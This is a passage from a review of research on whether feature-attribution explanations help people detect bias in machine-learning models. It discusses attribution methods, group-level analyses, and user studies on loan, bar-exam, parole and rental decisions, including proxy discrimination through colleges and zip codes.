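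Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. Warning people about possible shortcuts changed neither median. Only people who were warned and also saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a named concept such as "tag", tended to reject these classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

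These experiments are several years old and used small or standard image networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to evaluate explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argued that some explanations may be effective after all. But even with better models, a local explanation cannot highlight a feature that is absent from the case it explains.

### Hate speech detectors

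Attributions work better when people know in advance which features to watch. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that label online comments as toxic or not. To measure unfairness, they replaced words for one race, gender or religion with words for another and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They then calculated attributions for the original comment and took the largest absolute attribution on any of these identity words. If an attribution method can detect bias, this value should be large for comments where the swap changes the probability a lot.

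The study compared 16 variants of attribution methods on five models. BERT, an older and smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B, a generative language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each comment, gave these results for race:

| Method | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B | Faithfulness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
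| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |

Occlusion deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the output, while attention uses weights inside the network. Gradient methods produce a list of numbers for each word. The "mean" variants average the list, so positive and negative numbers can cancel out. The "L2" variants treat the list as a vector and take its length, which measures the size of the effect and ignores its direction. L2 variants were much better at detecting bias, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the direction right.

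Occlusion and several L2 variants also did well on other models and on a second dataset. The correlations are useful for BERT but low for Qwen3-4B, where even the best method, with a correlation of 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness between comments. That is still enough for rough sorting. When the researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions in half by gradient L2, swapping the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower.

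Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the identity words in a validation set and measuring the effect directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias may also alter the attributions, which would make comparisons between models unreliable.

### Why benchmark scores are a poor guide

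The last column of the table shows a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how much the output changes when the words with the highest attributions are hidden. A higher number should mean a more faithful explanation, yet it did not predict which methods would detect bias. The mean variant of integrated gradients scored twice as high as the L2 variant but detected bias less well. Occlusion with absolute values had one of the lowest scores but the highest correlation with unfairness.

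Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a method that scores well on faithfulness can still be poor at detecting bias. First, a faithfulness score covers every word in the comment, while a search for bias concerns only the identity words, so a method can rank the insults correctly and still misjudge the word "Muslim". Second, faithfulness tests hide words, whereas the unfairness measure replaces one group with another. Hiding "Muslim" may change the output a great deal even if replacing it with "Christian" would leave the output unchanged.

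The audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmark scores and people's judgments. None of the standard scores they checked had a positive relationship with how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. The version of the Shapley value that sets unknown inputs to zero scored best on one common faithfulness test, but participants were significantly more likely to call its charts confusing. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. Conditional values raised confidence the most, increasing the odds of a higher rating by 58% compared with no explanation.

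The interface in that audit showed only the four features with the largest attributions, as many commercial tools do. If gender had the fifth-largest bar in every case, the reviewers would never have seen it.

In a small test, Wang and colleagues asked six annotators to judge from attributions how much predictions on 48 comments relied on racial bias. The correlation between the annotators' ratings and measured unfairness was 0.43 for occlusion with absolute values and 0.34 for the version that also showed the direction. It was only 0.12 for the method the annotators found easiest to interpret.

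### Language models with long inputs

A loan model has perhaps a dozen inputs. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an AI teammate that reads a case file may receive thousands. The most obvious difficulty is the time and memory needed to compute attributions. For short online comments, Wang and colleagues needed 0.24 seconds per comment to calculate gradients for Qwen3-4B and 4.2 seconds for occlusion. Integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds and about 100 gigabytes of memory. Occlusion runs the model once for each token it removes, so a file of 5,000 tokens would need 5,000 runs, each on a much longer text.

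Long texts also repeat information. A file may call an applicant "she" forty times and also give her first name. Deleting one "she" changes almost nothing because the other mentions remain. Occlusion may therefore assign every mention a value near zero, even if gender decided the outcome. Shapley values would spread the credit over all forty, so each bar would be very short. Adding up the values for all the words that refer to a group helps. An incomplete list of these words may be good enough. Wang and colleagues cut theirs from 222 words per gender to a few pronouns with little loss in detecting bias.

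Choosing a baseline is also harder for text, because no text is obviously neutral. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as one possible baseline. A paraphrase that kept the word "she" would be a bad choice when looking for bias, because the method only explains differences from the baseline and would give that word no credit.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded such models because the attributions for the answer went mainly to the reasoning steps rather than to the original text. If a model writes "this applicant seems unreliable" and then recommends rejection, the attribution may correctly point to "unreliable", but the overseer still has to find out whether the applicant's gender led the model to write that word. Some researchers instead attribute outputs to a model's internal features.

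Asking a model whether stereotypes influenced its answers is no substitute for feature attributions. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B this about 4,000 predictions, its answer was yes for 86, and those 86 were less biased on average than the rest. Using GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, to judge the same predictions worked better. The 399 it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the others, but simple gradients still separated biased from unbiased predictions far more clearly.

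### Attributions as hypotheses

Defenders of attributions can accept all these results and reply that a bar is a reason to run a test. If the chart has a long bar beside "female", the overseer can change the entry to "male", leave everything else alone and see whether the recommendation changes. For a yes-or-no feature this takes one extra run of the model, or several if its answers vary from run to run. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend testing. They prove that enough runs will reveal whether a model responds to a feature, provided there is a limit to how steeply its output can change. In their example with ten continuous features, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of the models that respond, without false alarms.

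A direct test also guards against deception, because developers can build a model whose attributions look innocent while its decisions remain biased.

Attributions are still useful because nobody can test every combination of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs that might interact, and a text of 5,000 tokens has about 12.5 million. An attribution chart narrows down which pairs to test. An overseer who suspects a combined penalty can then change each feature separately, and then both together. For the older woman in the rescue example, changing either her age or her gender would remove the entire penalty, and changing both would have no further effect. That result would distinguish a combined penalty from two separate ones, which her attribution chart could not do.

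For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise confirming a suspected shortcut by calculating attributions for images that contain it and for the class it favours. For a loan model, this means looking at the charts for women the model rejected rather than for a random sample of applicants.

This kind of test covers only the features the overseer changes. If a model marks women down because of their college, changing "female" to "male" will not change its recommendation, and the model will appear fair.

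## Finding a pattern across many decisions

Systematic bias is a pattern across many decisions, so a chart of one decision cannot establish it. To show that a rescue agent scores older victims lower, someone has to compare attributions from many rescues. An analyst can do this afterwards with software, but a person working with the agent has to do it by eye.

### Averaging attributions by group

The simplest method uses the attributions for many decisions and a record of each person's group. For each feature, it calculates the difference between the groups' average attributions. The rescue agent, for example, scores victims on severity, distance and whether they are over 70. Its age attribution averages −1.4 for victims over 70 and +0.6 for the others. The gap of 2.0 equals the age penalty in the agent's rule, so an overseer can work out the penalty without seeing the rule.

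Splitting the victims by group is essential because the bars for age cancel out in the overall average. Since 30% of the victims are over 70, that average is 0.3 × (−1.4) + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. Many global charts avoid this cancellation by averaging the lengths of the bars and ignoring their direction. For age, this gives 0.84, which shows that the agent uses age but doesn't show whom this disadvantages.

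The gaps for the individual features add up to the gap between the groups' average scores. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose sex has no influence on whether they default. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier than men, and the breakdown attributes the gap to reported income. But the breakdown would look the same if women really earned less, so it cannot show whether their incomes were under-reported.

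Gaps can also cancel out. Suppose older victims in the rescue example are worse hurt, with an average severity of 6.4 against 4.4 for the others, and the software uses interventional values:

| Feature | Average attribution, over 70 | Average attribution, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | +1.4 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 70 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

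Both groups have the same average score, but the agent scores every older victim two points lower than an equally injured younger one. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, warn that a model can satisfy a group fairness criterion in this way while individual features favour different groups. One remedy is conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) defines Shapley values that add up to the score gap between groups in this comparison. Among victims of equal severity and distance, that gap is the full 2.0 points.

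The SHAP tutorial includes a similar case with two reporting errors. One shortened women's job histories, which made them look riskier, and the other hid some of their defaults from the training labels, which made them look safer. Men and women had no measurable difference in average score, but breaking the difference down by feature revealed both errors. The effect of the hidden defaults appeared under a shopping score that correlated with sex. When the tutorial added sex as an input, that effect moved to sex, while the effect under job history stayed where it was. Temporarily adding a protected feature can therefore help an analyst tell whether the fault lies in the training labels or in an input.

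Averages also ignore differences in spread, so two groups can have equal averages even when a cut-off on the score favours one of them. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) compare whole distributions of attributions. They train a second model to predict a person's group from the attributions, and treat better-than-chance accuracy as evidence of unequal treatment. In the table above, the second model could partly identify older victims from their severity bars alone. The test doesn't show whether the unequal treatment is justified.

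Comparing attributions also cannot replace checking outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that a model can violate demographic parity even if each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, and that it can satisfy parity when those distributions differ.

### Plotting attributions against feature values

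A scatter plot preserves detail that is lost in an average. Each dot represents one decision, with a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. When the rescue agent's age attributions are plotted this way, the dots lie at +0.6 for victims with recorded ages up to 70 and at −1.4 for older victims. The drop shows the cut-off at 70, which an analyst would have blurred by averaging the attributions separately for victims under and over 60.

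The plot can also expose a penalty for a combination of features. For the agent that subtracts 2.0 points only from women over 70, the age attributions of older victims form two rows, with women at −0.75 and men at −0.25. Two rows at the same age mean that something besides age changes the effect, and colouring the dots by gender shows that it is gender. The average age attributions, −0.5 for older victims and +0.5 for younger ones, hide this difference and suggest a general age penalty of 1.0.

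The analyst still has to choose which feature to plot and which to use for the colours, and with 20 features there are 380 such choices. When few people have a particular value of a feature, a handful of unusual cases can look like a trend.

### Comparing correct with incorrect decisions

Another approach requires a record of actual outcomes. The analyst sorts loan decisions into four groups (rightly accepted, wrongly accepted, rightly rejected and wrongly rejected) and compares the attributions in each. If "female" often has a large negative attribution among wrongly rejected applicants but rarely among rightly rejected ones, gender may be causing the errors.

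Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) recommend this comparison for AI that supports clinical decisions in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. They suggest calculating how often each feature is among the main contributors in each pile, along with the mean and standard deviation of its values. They caution that correct and incorrect predictions may have the same main contributors, and that the piles can overlap even if their means differ. In the rescue example, the age bar is −1.4 for every older victim, whether or not the agent was right, but it occurs at a different rate among the victims the agent wrongly left for later.

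The comparison depends on how complete and accurate the record is. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. And if prejudiced raters supplied the "correct" answers, decisions that follow their prejudice will be counted as correct.

### Clustering the explanations

Analysts can use clustering without naming a suspicious feature in advance. An algorithm takes a table of attributions, with one row per decision, and groups similar rows, so each cluster contains decisions that the model made for similar reasons. For the agent that penalises older women, clustering the age and gender bars gives four clusters. In one of them, both bars are negative and everybody is a woman over 70. An analyst could find the combined penalty this way without having thought of it.

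However, features with long bars tend to dominate the clusters. If severity ranges evenly from 0 to 10 in the original rescue example, its attributions range from −5 to +5, while the age attributions take only two values, 2.0 apart. An algorithm set to find two clusters would mainly separate the badly hurt from the lightly hurt. Rescaling the bars would give age more influence, but it would do the same for trivial features. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters, and choosing too few can merge a small group into a larger one.

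### Changing one feature at a time

The direct test, changing one feature while holding the rest fixed, also works across many cases and needs no attributions. The analyst runs it on a set of past decisions and counts how many change.

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) ran this check on decision trees that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each of 1,000 people, their software looked for a change in a sensitive feature that would reverse the prediction. In a tree with up to five levels of questions, changing sex alone reversed 12.0% of predictions, changing age alone reversed 9.5%, and changing race alone reversed none. In a tree with up to three levels, changing sex alone reversed none. State and colleagues treat a reversal as initial evidence of discrimination that calls for further investigation.

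They also tested trees trained to imitate a more complex model. In the smallest tree, changing sex alone reversed 6.9% of predictions and changing age alone reversed 5.1%, so changing just one of the two features could reverse at most 12.0%. When the software could change either or both, it reversed 13.2%. At least 1.2% of predictions therefore reversed only when both features changed, and checking one feature at a time would have missed them. However, the tree's predictions differed from the original model's in about 8% of cases, so some of these reversals may not occur in the original.

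Counting reversals also misses smaller effects. Changing a victim's age group always moves the rescue agent's score by 2.0, but it changes the order of rescue only if another victim's score is close enough. Recording the score itself is more informative. A ceteris-paribus profile is a curve of the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. An individual conditional expectation plot puts the curves for many people on one chart, and a partial dependence plot shows their average. For the agent that penalises older women, every woman's curve falls by 2.0 at age 70 and every man's stays flat. If half the victims are women, the average curve falls by 1.0, which doesn't match the effect for any victim.

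Across many cases, as in a single one, changing only the protected feature misses any bias that runs through a proxy.

### Ten cases, one at a time

A supervisor watching the rescue agent sees three bars for each victim, or 30 bars for ten victims, with no table of averages. To notice the age penalty, the supervisor has to remember the age bars from earlier cases, sort them by the victims' ages and disregard severity and distance, which vary from one victim to the next. The supervisor may also see too few older victims to compare. If 30% of victims are over 70, a random set of ten will include at most one victim over 70 about 15% of the time.

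Outcomes are an even weaker guide. Suppose a fair lender accepts half of all applicants, and an overseer sees five women and five men. By chance alone, fewer women than men will be accepted in about 38% of these batches. Attributions are less affected by chance because they separate one feature's effect on the score from the effects of everything else. For the linear rescue rule, the charts of one older and one younger victim are enough to show how the rule treats age, but the supervisor has to think of comparing their age bars.

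### The effect of chart design

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied how chart design affects what people notice. Each of the 818 participants, mostly non-experts, saw one design. The model recommended loans to 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in a test set. Participants judged three men, three women, and a seventh case showing a man and a woman who were identical except for sex, only one of whom got the loan. Because the seventh case gave participants a ready-made single-feature check, the task was easier than ordinary oversight.

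The first part of the study compared six existing designs:

| Design | What people saw | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars in two directions, with values and outcome probabilities | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Bars leading from the baseline to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions packed into one bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
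| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | Charts of how the output changes with each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule for the prediction, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Comprehension measures how well people answered questions about the model's decision and the features behind it. Perceived bias measures whether they saw the model as biased, for example by answering "no" when asked if it was fair. Both were lowest with the two designs that left people to infer the size of each feature's effect.

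People who understood the model better trusted it less (r = −0.28), and perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship. Those who understood the model better tended to see more bias, and those who saw more bias tended to trust it less. Comprehension had no significant direct effect on trust. Lower trust is the right response to this model, so a designer who chose the chart that inspired the most trust would have chosen one of the least informative.

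Three controlled experiments followed. In the first, some participants could hover over the ceteris-paribus charts to see explicit attribution values. This raised comprehension by d = 0.68 and perceived bias by d = 0.22, and lowered trust by d = 0.26, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The effect on perceived bias is small. If the scores were normally distributed, a random person who could see the values would perceive more bias than one who couldn't about 56% of the time. The perceived-bias score measures suspicion, so somebody who called every model unfair would also score highly, but Kaufman and colleagues describe the increase as more accurate detection.

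The second experiment partly answers that objection. It used the same chart design for two models, the biased model and a fairer one trained to give loans at similar rates to men and women and to older and younger people. Participants saw less bias in the fairer model (d = −0.33) and trusted it more (d = 0.44), so the model's behaviour did affect their suspicions. Some still called the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

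The third experiment kept the model biased and changed only the display. Compared with a simpler display, a busier one with extra charts that appeared on hovering reduced perceived bias (d = 0.27) and raised trust (d = 0.20). Comprehension hardly differed. A vendor could therefore make a biased model look fairer without removing any information.

People's judgments were much more strongly associated with their own interests than with any of these design changes. Participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or who agreed that it should refuse them, trusted it far more (d = 1.26) and saw much less bias (d = −0.98) than other participants did.

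### Trust junk

Displays can also distract people with true but irrelevant facts. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black male law graduate will fail the bar exam and every other graduate will pass. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

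The participants each reviewed eight candidates, in one of three conditions:

- Baseline (28 people): the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who developed the model.
- Model (27 people): the same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- Everything (28 people): all of that, plus charts comparing the candidate's characteristics with the training data, and profiles of three similar candidates.

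The similar candidates came with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed this rule.

In the baseline condition, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender when they described the model in their own words. Fewer did so in each of the other conditions. One participant wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias." Only three people in the experiment came close to identifying what the model relied on, and nobody got it fully right.

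The additional material also increased support for the model. Participants who saw everything agreed with 82.6% of its predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions, and their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 in the baseline and 4.8 in both other conditions. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly, possibly because the groups were small.

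Most people missed the pattern, even though eight cases and such a simple rule made it about as obvious as it could be. The experiment shows that a long explanation can be worse than a short one if it omits the features that drive the decision, but it does not show how people would have done with attributions.

### Global explanations and fairness metrics

One response is to show people the pattern instead of expecting them to find it. CLIX-M, the 14-item clinical checklist, includes an item on bias and fairness where developers should report how they used explanations to look for bias, what they found and whether they improved the model as a result. Brankovic and colleagues recommend global explanations for finding bias, because a disproportionately large role for age, race or gender could indicate a systematic problem. They advise combining these explanations with fairness metrics such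 as disparate impact (the parity ratio) or equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates.

Feature attributions and group metrics complement each other. In the rescue example, the gaps cancel, so comparing average scores shows no difference, but the attributions show the penalty. If a model discriminates through a permitted feature, the protected feature's attribution may be zero, but the metric can still show that a group is disadvantaged. Neither is enough to determine whether the difference is justified. In medicine, for example, age is often a legitimate predictor.

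Another item on the CLIX-M checklist is how certain the explanations are. Developers can repeatedly draw random samples of the data, for example 70% at a time, and recalculate the global explanation for each. If a gap between groups changes direction from sample to sample, it is probably noise. Brankovic and colleagues based CLIX-M on interviews and earlier research and call it provisional. They illustrate it with hypothetical systems, so there is no evidence yet that using it uncovers more bias.

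*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that some studies found global explanations improved users' understanding and reduced excessive trust, while others found they only added work. The favourable results came mostly from tasks such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend, where people cannot easily check a prediction against the data. Global explanations helped less when users could read the underlying text and judge for themselves.

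In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed a global bias chart to 48 people making simulated parole decisions. A line marked the AI's overall ethnic bias, and a bar for each feature showed its contribution. They propose calculating each bar by shuffling that feature's values among the candidates and measuring how much the gap between groups changes. In the experiment, however, they simulated both the AI's advice and the charts.

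Even with the answer on the screen, participants identified the size of the bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They agreed with 56.6% of the AI's recommendations with the chart and 58.9% without it. The difference was not significant.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that people decided more fairly with the chart, but the improvement they observed is close to what chance alone would produce. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for male and for female candidates was 24 percentage points without AI, 17 with AI advice, and 11 with advice and the chart. Participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation that these unequal numbers would not matter, but chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Accuracy was about 60% throughout, and a completely unbiased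 person with that accuracy would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

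## Bias through protected features and through proxies

A person who notices the same bar in profile after profile still has to decide whether it shows bias. This is fairly easy if the bar is labeled "female", because most people know that a lender should not mark applicants down for being women. It is harder if the label is a college or a zip code, because nothing in the chart links that feature to a protected group.

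*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives three conditions for a rule to discriminate by proxy. Something the rule computes must be strongly associated with the protected group and must influence the output. Someone must also judge its use unacceptable, since a business need can justify some proxies. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls the association "proxy capacity" and the influence "proxy use".

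Datta and colleagues illustrate proxy use with a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white ones, it uses zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, zip code influences its decisions just as much but is not a proxy for race. A bank could also favour white neighbourhoods and hide it by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Race and outcome would then no longer be associated, so the parity ratio would not reveal the bias.

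An attribution chart could show a long bar beside zip code in all three cases. The bar measures how much zip code influences the AI's output, so the overseer has to learn from another source how zip code relates to the protected feature. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases where proxies absorb the protected feature's attribution and make discrimination look neutral.

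### The loan experiment

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people make the connection by themselves. They recruited 369 people in the United States through an online platform and kept the 350 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 119 worked with a loan model that used the applicant's gender, and 231 with one that used the applicant's university and penalised women's colleges. Of the two features, participants saw only the one their model used. For 206 participants, the predictions came with charts, while the other 144 saw only the profile and the prediction.

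The length of each bar was the normalised value multiplied by the model's weight for a number such as the loan amount, and just the weight for a category such as gender or university. The bar beside "female" was therefore the same in every woman's profile, which should have made the pattern easier to spot. However, the model also used nine loan features that participants never saw, so the visible bars did not account for the whole prediction.

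Each participant judged ten applicants, answered a survey, received information about the model's bias, judged ten more applicants and answered a second survey. Nobody mentioned fairness to participants until after the first round, so that round shows what people notice without a prompt. The first survey then asked whether the AI system was fair across genders. It also asked why participants had disagreed with the AI, and listed unfairness to one gender as a possible answer.

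### Perceived fairness, parity and accuracy

The table shows how the first-round results of people with charts differed from those of people without. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the model was fair (five-point scale) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Share citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | +33 points* | −3 points |
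| Acceptance of women | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Acceptance of men | −4 points | 0 |
| Parity ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Accuracy | +4 points* | +2 points* |

The charts helped people notice the direct bias. People who saw a bar beside gender rated the model almost a point less fair, and many more of them gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. A bar beside a college had no such effect. The charts made the model that used college seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, so people may well have noticed a pattern without recognising it as gender bias. Participants who generally trusted AI were especially likely to rate this model as fair.

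Decisions became less fair with both models. Each participant judged five women, so a drop of 13 percentage points means about two fewer women accepted for every three participants, and a drop of 7 points means about one fewer. The human-AI teams were still fairer than the model alone, which had a parity ratio of about 0.67, but the charts moved the teams' ratio closer to the model's. In the gender condition, the charts made people both call the model unfair and reject more women. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) also found that explanations changed perceptions of fairness but did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

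The gain in accuracy is not evidence of better judgement, because anyone who adopted the model's bias gained accuracy automatically. The researchers had invented the applicants' genders, so they couldn't check decisions against the original repayment records. They instead estimated each applicant's chance of repaying from the real features and the invented gender. Suppose half of all borrowers repay on time, and an applicant's real features also suggest a 50% chance. The estimate becomes 40% for a woman and 60% for a man. Someone who predicts "late" for the woman and "complete" for the man can expect to be right 60% of the time, whereas someone who treats them alike can expect 50%.

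Participants also explained some of their decisions in writing. When the chart included gender, many wrote that they were trying to "ignore gender", and those who mentioned gender tended to predict "complete" for women or to answer "neutral". With the college model, people who had no chart relied on their own opinions of the schools, and one wrote that they had "never heard of Kenyon College". People with charts tended to judge the schools as the model did. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

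That reason was mistaken. Goyal and colleagues had chosen only liberal arts colleges with similar rankings and assigned them to applicants based on gender, so a women's college predicted late repayment only because of its link with gender. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* discusses one legal definition under which a proxy is discriminatory for this reason. But a participant who saw a red bar beside an unfamiliar college could easily think of a more innocent explanation. Correll and colleagues deliberately encouraged such explanations in their bar-exam experiment by showing how high or low candidates stood on features the model ignored.

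### Do explanations help people rationalise a bias?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Some written comments fit this idea. Even after learning that the model was biased, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that charts make every recommendation more persuasive. Suppose that people would accept 60% of women and 60% of men on their own, while the model accepts 40% of women and 60% of men. If a chart moves people halfway towards the model, their acceptance of women falls by 10 percentage points and their acceptance of men stays the same. This is close to what happened in the experiment, and it doesn't require people to reason about women or their colleges. The experiment did not include an unbiased model,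 which would have helped to separate the two explanations and shown how often people with charts would accuse a fair model of bias.

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) included a more biased model, a less biased model and a group without any AI. The 459 participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in real New York Airbnb listings. The AI predicted the lowest price each host would accept. Some participants also saw the listing's features coloured by their SHAP values, with red for features that raised the predicted price and blue for those that lowered it. These features included the host's race, and in the more biased model's explanations, being Black consistently lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

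The researchers subtracted each participant's average bid to white hosts from their average bid to Black hosts, measuring bids as a share of the client's budget. The median difference was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them, which on a $200 budget means $2.20 and $4.60 less for Black hosts. Participants also bid on two very similar listings in a row, one from a Black host and one from a white host. For these pairs, the median difference on the same budget was zero without explanations and $7.20 with them. Both effects of explanations were significant but small. They are averages over the two models, so they do not show that explanations did more harm when the model was more biased.

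Wang, Liang and Yin also measured how far the AI moved each bid from the average bid of people who had no AI. When the AI suggested a price below that average, participants with explanations moved further towards it for Black hosts than for white ones. The effect of explanations on this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.061), so it is only weak evidence against the simpler account, in which explanations make all recommendations equally persuasive.

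They too suggest that explanations may have led people to "justify" the bias, in this case as a hidden pattern in the data. Participants had a financial reason to do so, because they earned most by bidding as little as the host would accept, and Black hosts did ask for less, with an average of $135 against $162 for white hosts with similar listings. Both experiments rewarded people for following the bias, one through measured accuracy and the other through money. An overseer whose employer judges them only on default rates might face a similar incentive. In the rental experiment, the groups no longer differed when participants went on to bid without the AI.

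### Disclosing the bias and the correlation

Between the two rounds of the loan experiment, every participant received a bias disclosure, which explained the four-fifths rule and stated that the model had failed it in the first round. Of the people working with the college model, 117 also received a correlation disclosure, a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other 114 read only that AI systems can discriminate through unexpected features, with zip code and race as the example.

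The next table shows how the results changed from the first round to the second. An asterisk again marks a significant change.

| Model used | Charts | Disclosure | Fairness rating | Acceptance of women | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| College | No | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
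| College | No | Bias and correlation | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| College | Yes | Bias | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| College | Yes | Bias and correlation | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

People whose charts already showed a bar for gender hardly changed their opinion of the model, which was low to begin with, but they accepted more women. With the college model, people who learned about both the bias and the colleges rated the model as less fair with or without charts, but their decisions became significantly fairer only if they had charts.

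This makes sense, because someone who knows which colleges are for women can't tell without a chart whether the college affected a particular prediction, while someone with only a chart can see the penalty but may not realise whom it affects. One participant who received only the bias disclosure thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about gender discrimination, but did not know how to find it in the charts. A participant who had all the information called a "late" prediction unfair because the model "placed a strong negative value on the college".

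The differences between groups are less certain than the asterisks for significance make them look. The groups without charts were smaller, so the same improvement was less likely to count as significant. Among people who received both disclosures, parity rose by 0.16 with charts and by 0.06 without. This difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Parity rose by 0.10 among people with charts who received only the bias disclosure, and the difference between that and 0.16 could also be due to chance. The correlation disclosure had a much clearer effect on recognition of unfairness. Among people with charts, the share who cited unfairness as a reason to disagree rose by 22 percentage points with the correlation disclosure, compared with 3 points with the bias disclosure alone.

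The disclosures also did little more than offset the harm the charts had done. Goyal and colleagues compared people who had both charts and disclosures with people who had neither. With both, the parity ratio was only 0.03 higher for the college model with full disclosure and 0.01 higher for the gender model. Neither difference was significant. People who had both were better at recognising the bias, but their decisions were about as unequal as those of people who had neither. Goyal and colleagues therefore do not recommend the combination for making decisions fairer, though they think disclosures may help where an organisation is going to show explanations anyway.

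Some participants recognised the bias and still didn't accept the applicant. Many of them answered "neutral", which counted as rejecting a woman with a "late" prediction even if the participant was only hesitating. Others couldn't remember which colleges were for women, because that information had appeared on an earlier screen. A label beside the college's name in each profile might have helped them.

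Every group received a disclosure before judging a second set of applicants, so practice may explain part of the change. The first survey may also have contributed, because it asked everyone whether the AI was fair across genders and which features might have caused a bias. The options included "university" for people who had seen that feature.

### Finding the correlations

Goyal and colleagues created their data, so they could tell participants which colleges were associated with women. A real lender may not know of such associations. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, notes that lenders rarely observe protected characteristics and usually estimate them, for example from surnames and addresses. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, also argues that an overall correlation can miss a proxy that identifies only part of a group.

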